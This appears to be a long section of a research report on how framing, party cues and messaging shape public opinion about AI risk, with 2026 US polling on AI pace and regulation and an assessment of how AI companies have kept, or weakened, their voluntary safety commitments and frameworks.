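The word "community" might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect the other player to cooperate. In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) designed experiments to separate these explanations. They first confirmed that people cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". They then ran one version in which only one of the two players controlled her own choice, and another in which the second player knew what the first had done before choosing. In both versions, the difference in cooperation between the two names disappeared.

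If the name had created a desire to cooperate, it should have worked in these versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name acts as a coordination device, which helps each player guess what the other will do. Dreber and colleagues (2013) support this conclusion with an experiment in which changing the description of a dictator game made no difference to how much people gave. In that game, one person divides money and the other only receives it, so the divider has nothing to guess.

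The same name can also create different expectations in different groups. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more when the game was called Wall Street than when it was called Community, the reverse of the usual result. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. In 2023, *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reported mixed effects of framing in a series of shared-fund games, but players' beliefs and their concern for others both predicted how much they gave. The evidence therefore favours expectations as the explanation, but a friendly name may not raise them.

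This makes a frame fragile. If two-thirds of players cooperate in the first round and pairs form at random, both players cooperate in only 44% of pairs. In the other 56%, at least one player defects, and anyone who met a defector then has better evidence about their partner than the name of the game. A friendly name still helps, because if only one-third cooperated, both players would cooperate in just 11% of pairs. After the first round, though, the players have to sustain the expectation of cooperation through their own choices.

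In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of being safe still cuts corners. A joint declaration that raised this estimate to 75% would lead it to stop. If it then learned that the rival had skipped a test and lowered its estimate to 50%, it would cut corners again, because the declaration did not change the payoffs. The names changed players' choices in the laboratory even though the money payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, probably because many players were conditional cooperators.

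Leaders' influence on expectations is similarly limited. Gächter and Renner (2018) ran a shared-fund game in which one member of each group contributed first and the others could see the amount. These leaders strongly influenced what their followers expected and gave at first. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had given than to the leader's latest contribution, so a leader could do little to help a group that had started badly. A chief executive who calls for restraint may therefore have the most influence before anyone has had a chance to defect.

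### Competing frames and fading memories

Citizens usually form opinions about AI without playing any game, and they hear from several sides. Chong and Druckman (2007) tested how competing frames affect opinions. They first measured how strong people found various arguments about limiting urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally, then gave the arguments to adults and college students. For example, people found protecting open space a strong argument for limiting growth and the cost of housing a strong argument against it.

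The strength of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out, while a strong argument usually beat a weak one. A weak argument could push people away from the position it supported when they heard it next to a strong opposing one. Competition therefore limits what a campaign can achieve through repetition, but it does not fully protect the public from framing.

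This balance depends on people hearing both sides at about the same time. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman (2010) separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message kept their opinions longer. A warning about AI in January might therefore have less influence than an advertisement about its benefits in October, even if the two would have balanced each other when seen together.

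Some effects fade much faster than others. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised when and where television advertisements ran in a campaign for governor of Texas. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested newspaper opinion pieces on about 3,600 members of the public and 2,200 policy professionals. The pieces moved opinions by roughly half a standard deviation at first, and part of the effect remained a month later. An article has more room than a thirty-second advertisement for reasons that people can remember. But readers were not given an opposing article, so the experiment may show how long an argument's effect lasts when nobody answers it.

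### Following a party

Most people learn where their party stands on an issue long before they read a detailed argument about it. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) studied how people form opinions when they see both party positions and arguments. They asked Americans about oil and gas drilling and about the DREAM Act, a proposal to let some young immigrants stay in the country. They varied the strength of the arguments, which party supported each side, and whether the parties were described as far apart or close together.

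People tended to choose the side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close, even if their own party backed the other side. When the parties seemed polarised, people followed their party, gave much less weight to the quality of the arguments, and became more confident in the opinions they had formed this way.

Several other experiments show that cues can move opinions about policy. In Cohen (2003), students judged a welfare policy largely by which party supported it, regardless of whether it was generous or harsh, but they denied that the party had influenced them. Broockman and Butler (2017) worked with American state legislators who sent constituents letters on policy questions. Many constituents adopted their legislator's position even when the letter gave almost no reasons for it. This is stronger evidence than most survey experiments provide, because the constituents received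 actual letters from their own legislators.

Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) followed Danish voters over five survey waves, during which two parties suddenly reversed their positions on welfare benefits. Supporters of those parties changed their opinions quickly and substantially, including many who had previously held the opposite view. The study did not randomly assign voters to parties, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the change to anything other than the parties' reversals.

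People can also resist their leaders' cues. When Bullock (2011) gave participants fuller descriptions of health care policies than such experiments usually provide, the policy's content affected their views at least as much as the party cue did. In a larger test by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), 4,531 American partisans considered 24 issues. Some learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took one side, and some read arguments for the other side. The leaders' positions often had more influence than the arguments, but the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people also learned that their leader disagreed.

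This is hard to reconcile with the claim that party cues make people weigh arguments less. Druckman and colleagues told participants that the parties were polarised, which may have strengthened the cue, and they covered only two issues. The wider evidence suggests that a party leader who opposes an AI safety rule would probably reduce followers' support for it without stopping them from responding to arguments in its favour. Advocates would then have to win back the lost support.

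### Messages about AI

Some critics fear that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three experiments on a total of 10,800 people. One group saw five headlines about existential threats, each with a short introduction. Other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

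The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all were false, so they adjusted the p-values. The adjusted values appear in brackets below, next to the effect of reading about existential risks.

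| Belief | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 (below 0.01), first experiment | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (below 0.01), first experiment | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10 scale) | −0.42 (0.051), second experiment | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1–10 scale) | +0.36 (0.37), second experiment | +0.07 (0.71) |

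The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, but the 0.28 increase is modest on a scale with a range of four points, and the effect was weaker in the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale. Only the result in the third row gives any support to the distraction hypothesis, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger but not an exact repeat because it had no British participants. Whatever they had read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them.

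The findings concern individuals' beliefs. A person can worry about fraud and extinction at once, but parliamentary committees have limited hearings and funding agencies have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open whether warnings about existential risk affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible, which a survey of individuals could not confirm or rule out.

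Greater concern also does not necessarily lead people to support a policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the danger relates to their own lives. They read the evidence, including their own message tests, as showing that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a message can make extinction seem more plausible without leading people to call a politician.

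Messages about jobs seem able to change some people's views on policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), in which describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as misuse of surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions, but it also depends on ideology and trust in institutions. Messages about jobs may also be of limited use to a campaigner who wants pacing, because someone worried about unemployment may prefer retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which gives safety researchers more time.

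### Who delivers the message

Few experiments vary the party or company behind an AI safety message, so most of the evidence about messengers comes from other topics. Druckman (2001) gave students the same argument about welfare policy and attributed it to either Colin Powell, the retired general, or Jerry Springer, the talk show host. The argument changed opinions when it was attributed to Powell but not to Springer. People apparently judge whether a speaker is credible before accepting their framing of an issue.

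AI executives know the technology but also profit from it, which makes their credibility hard to predict. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) found that corrections of false claims about climate change were most persuasive when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's apparent interest. Executives who ask for rules that would delay their own products might gain credibility in the same way. But listeners could also suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are, or of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. An experiment would have to measure which of these motives people attribute to the executives.

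*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation. These findings are correlational, so they do not show how someone who distrusts a company would respond if that company asked for regulation.

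### The race with China

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and told them all that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read an article saying that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official. A second group read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read a similar warning, with an appeal by the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. The rest read no article.

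Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether America should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The articles people read beforehand had little effect, except that those who read Musk's warning were less supportive of military investment. The call to stay ahead did not noticeably increase support for it, perhaps because everyone, including the people who saw no article, had already read about a race. Because the speaker changed along with the message, the experiment also can't show how much of the warning's effect was due to Musk.

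Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argue that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, because it can make countries feel insecure, discourage careful discussion and turn potential partners into enemies. Such talk may also start a real race, in which developers have less time for precautions. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend presenting AI as a shared priority for humanity.

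The experiments on names make this argument more plausible. If race rhetoric works like the name "Wall Street", it lowers each side's expectation that the other will be careful. Its effect could also last longer than that of a hopeful frame, because distrust, as Askell and colleagues warned, can reinforce itself. A developer that trusts its rival can find out whether that trust was misplaced, but if both cut corners, each may never learn that the other would have been careful.

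No experiment appears to have tested the whole argument. A full test would have to show that race rhetoric changes what developers or officials expect of their rivals, that these expectations change decisions about safety, and that rivals respond by taking more risks. Zhang and Dafoe measured only the public's policy preferences. In the AI race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, players made decisions about safety, but everyone received the same description of a contest for "technological supremacy". Researchers could test part of the argument by rerunning that game and describing it to half the players as a joint effort to develop a safe technology.

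### One message and years of argument

Most of these experiments show that a message *can* change an answer, usually within minutes. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out that most framing research examines a single moment, although policy debates continue over time. Researchers also usually choose what participants read. When Druckman and colleagues let people choose their own articles about health care policy over several sessions, the early frame no longer faded as it had in other studies. People sought out information that fitted their first opinion, and later frames hardly moved them. The first widely heard account of AI risk could therefore influence opinion for longer than a survey with assigned headlines would suggest.

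A survey experiment can also underestimate the effect of a message that people already know. People in a control group today have probably heard that AI might threaten humanity, so comparing them with people who have just read five more headlines about it measures only the effect of the extra headlines, not the effect that years of such warnings have already had on both groups.

In other cases, the survey setting exaggerates a message's effect because participants have to pay attention to it. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact with nine of their own and estimated that the contact had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Campaigns that contacted voters long before an election sometimes persuaded them at first, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns were more successful at persuading people in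 primaries and ballot measure votes, where people could not simply follow a party label. A vote on delaying more powerful AI models would be more like these ballot measures than a general election, unless the parties had already taken opposite sides.

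## Opinion polls on AI safety

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026, soon after President Trump had rejected a slowdown in AI development and several AI executives had called for one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, which is generally more reliable than using volunteers.

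In the poll covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. Around half gave the same importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. People could rate every goal as very important, so their answers don't show which goals they would give up for others.

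### The pace of development

Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February. YouGov found 71% in early May (YouGov, 2026), 65% three weeks later (YouGov, 2026), and 63% in July. The other answers help explain the differences.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion |
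|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The fall from 71% to 65% in May probably does not reflect a drop in concern, because YouGov's first poll apparently offered no "not sure" option, so undecided people had to choose a side. Excluding undecided respondents, 74% in the second poll thought AI was moving too fast. The same adjustment raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75%, but AP-NORC's only from 64% to 65%. The Pew and AP-NORC polls therefore found different balances of opinion despite their similar headline figures, and together they show no sign that concern about pace grew between February and September.

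Small changes in a question's subject may also matter. In January, Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, and 6 in 10 said it was moving too quickly. That month, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people online about the pace of AI's advance, and 57% said it was too fast.

In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, August 2026) reported that the share was still about half, although concern among young adults was rising.

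### The gap between the parties

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. This 22-point gap is much wider than any YouGov found in the spring and summer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a wide partisan gap in a two-wave survey of about 1,300 adults, which asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

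| Question and pollster | Dates (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast, YouGov | 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is moving too fast, YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is moving too fast, YouGov | 25–27 July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI is moving too fast, AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Too little regulation, Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
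| Too little regulation, Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |

It is unclear whether the parties moved apart on pace because their leaders took sides in September, as the experiments on party cues would predict. No pollster appears to have published answers to the same question from before and after the leaders spoke, and AP-NORC and YouGov differ in their wording, samples and answer options. YouGov's own gap between the parties had also grown from 5 points to 12 before September, though that change could be chance. With 500 people from each party, the gap could easily move by 8 points between two polls without any real change in opinion.

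The Annenberg figures are more comparable with each other because 93% of the first wave's respondents also took part in the second. They show the parties were already far apart on regulation in the spring.

Older trends also show concern about AI growing among liberals and Democrats. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Two readings three years apart cannot show when liberals' concern rose. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* describes a similar shift, although Republicans used to be the more concerned party. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.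 Most of that rise came while Joe Biden was president, so opposition to Trump cannot explain all of it.

The apparent divide between the parties also depends on the question. In May 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought regulation should put protecting the public above promoting innovation. In July, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reported that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported a new federal agency to monitor AI. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in mid-September that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

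The parties therefore seem to agree more on what the government should aim for than on how bad things are now. A Republican who wants AI under human control may believe that a Republican administration is already handling the issue.

### Questions that state a cost

Poll respondents give up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast, and many may expect to lose nothing from regulation either. Commenting on an April 2025 poll, David Byler of the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights said that people with normal jobs "don't lose anything by regulating AI" (Mountain Media News, *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2025). He added that AI's supporters would disagree because they think regulation holds back innovation. Even if they are right, voters may not notice the effects, such as a medicine arriving two years later than it otherwise would have.

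Some questions mention a drawback of slower development. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. This is better evidence of support for caution than a question about pace alone, because voters had to pass over a goal that many of them share. But it doesn't show that they would accept China taking the lead.

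According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The country can do both only if China slows down too or is already well behind. Some respondents may be conditional cooperators, who would accept a delay if China accepted one. Others may not have noticed the conflict. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask whether America should slow down even if China did not.

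An agreement with China would remove much of the conflict, but polls differ on how popular one would be. A May 2026 Fox News poll found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured independence. Two months later, the Program for Public Consultation found that large majorities of both parties favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Fox made voters choose between coordination and independence, whereas the treaty question didn't mention anything they would have to give up. Support for a real treaty might therefore shrink once its opponents described it as a loss of independence.

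None of these questions specifies how much a delay would reduce growth or raise the price of a service. The closest substitute is the opinion of frequent AI users, who would probably notice a delay most. In the summer, 63% of those who used AI many times a month or almost every day told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71% of those who had not used it in the past month. Frequent users are slightly less likely to want more regulation, but most still do, at least when no drawbacks are mentioned.

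### Elections and other actions

In January 2026, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to the public, according to Blue Rose Research, although it had risen more than any other issue in the previous year. A politician could safely disappoint people on AI if she pleased them on the issues they rank highest.

Polls from campaign groups give a different impression. Demand Progress, which opposes efforts to block US states from regulating AI, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters in late 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that 61% of Democrats would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed such an effort. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest by another campaign group, cites a finding that 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks were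 so large. That wording gives voters a reason to support regulation but none to oppose it. Both questions also present AI on its own, whereas real candidates also have a party and positions on other issues, such as taxes.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test of public opinion, though mainly about data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, and CBS concludes that the opposition helped Democratic candidates.

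The opponents' votes alone do not show that data centres changed how people voted. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans had voted, all for their own party, 56% of the opponents would have voted for Democrats without data centres changing any votes. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a separate survey of about 80,000 voters, most of whom considered the economy or the state of democracy the country's top issue.

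Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of support for AI safety. Earlier CBS polling linked it to worries about the environment and local resources. Between the two Annenberg waves, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. The share who expected AI to harm the country did not rise. Residents who block a data centre may lose some tax revenue, but they protect their own surroundings, and the developer can try to build elsewhere.

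People could also act on their concerns by using AI less. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans' use of AI had increased even though their views of it had become more negative. In the Annenberg survey, however, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the two waves, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. These changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce. They might reflect disapproval, summer holidays or fading novelty, but the survey had no question about the reasons. No comparable series appears to track donations or protests over AI safety.

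### Trust in parties, companies and governments

People who want the government to control AI do not necessarily trust either party to do it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of the people who identified with a party thought it was better on AI. In April, by contrast, Fox News (2026) had reported that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans. Almost all the voters in that poll picked a party, but many may have had only a weak preference and picked one because they had to choose.

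Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. The public is therefore unlikely to put much trust in a developer's voluntary promise. But people who also distrust the government may be reluctant to make sacrifices it asks for.

Many people also do not trust foreign powers to regulate AI. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans were among the most worried about AI in daily life, with 50% more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the surveyed countries and 16% in South Korea. People in less worried countries can still want regulation. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and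 the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier.

Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The question was also about products in general, so someone who likes a translation app could agree and still want developers to delay a more dangerous model.

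## AI developers' written safety commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made written safety commitments to the White House, and nine more signed over the following year. The commitments were public and voluntary. The White House set no penalties for breaking them and no system for checking compliance, so a company could benefit from the publicity of signing without doing what it had promised.

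The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. The July text covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and any other model then available, so it left out the products the companies were already selling.

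### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence on each in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each item. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

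On average, the companies met 53% of the items. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Some items were much more popular than others:

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 |
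| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Joining a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| Testing for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies scored best on commitments that they had other reasons to keep or that required very little of them. For example, describing a model's abilities helps to sell it. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

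Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the lower figure fits their other numbers. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two items out of three. Companies scored highest on labelling sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because those that make neither got full marks. The eight that do averaged 84%.

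A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Except in their commitment to report publicly, the companies had not promised to publish proof that they did what they had promised, and a company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details secret. Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. A careful but secretive company can therefore score worse than a careless one that publishes a lot.

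The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. One scored item was joining a forum that shares information on risks, and membership earned most of the points for it, but that item accounts for only 3 points of the 33-point gap. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but they are also some of the richest companies in the study, and all six signed in the first round. Without scores from before 2023, or from similar companies that never signed, nobody can tell how much of this work the companies would have done anyway.

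### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

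Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI had issued only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, missed the deadline. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, was still urging both to publish a full framework.

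A published framework is easy to check for and takes fairly little effort to write, so a deadline unsurprisingly led to several. But they have mattered more than their voluntary status suggests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with frameworks and report that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices matched the Californian and European requirements.

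California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still revise its framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the change and its reasons.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses newer evidence, up to 3 June 2026, and relies more on expert judgement. The institute collected evidence, mostly from public documents, on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each area and then across all six.

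| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
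| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

Even the leaders did much worse on existential safety than on sharing information. Existential safety covers developers' plans and research for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

The institute also sent the companies a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it. These four also have the lowest scores. Companies with little to report may not bother to answer, but not answering can also lower a score because it leaves the experts with less evidence. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice and cannot verify companies' claims. It also says it could not assess spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely reveal it.

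The index is also not neutral, because one indicator gives companies credit for completing the institute's own survey and another for endorsing the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The grades are therefore more useful for spotting large differences between companies than for ranking Z.ai above Alibaba.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some now made restraint depend on what competitors did.

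In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. According to The Decoder, the clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

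Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The changes divided safety experts, several of whom commended OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI emphasised stronger requirements for reducing risk.

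The case for the clause is that withholding a model does little good if people can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because small increases from several developers can add up. Suppose a reckless developer's model creates a 5% chance of disaster. A second developer could relax its safeguards, add half a percentage point and reasonably call the increase small. If ten developers did the same, the total would rise to about 10%.

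### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund quote the company's earlier promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits this promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

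Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The February text defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is far ahead of everyone else, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

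The commitment to match safe competitors will be hard to trigger. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of making a convincing case for their safety, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33%. The commitment to delay when ahead is closer to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' race model that a team with a large enough lead can be completely safe and still win.

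Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, repeats the argument and the concession.

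This argument is right that one company's pause cannot protect the world from other companies. It also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, which every developer can believe about itself, and that its pause would not lead anyone else to slow down. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning and prompted governments to act. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect while the company continues to deploy the model.

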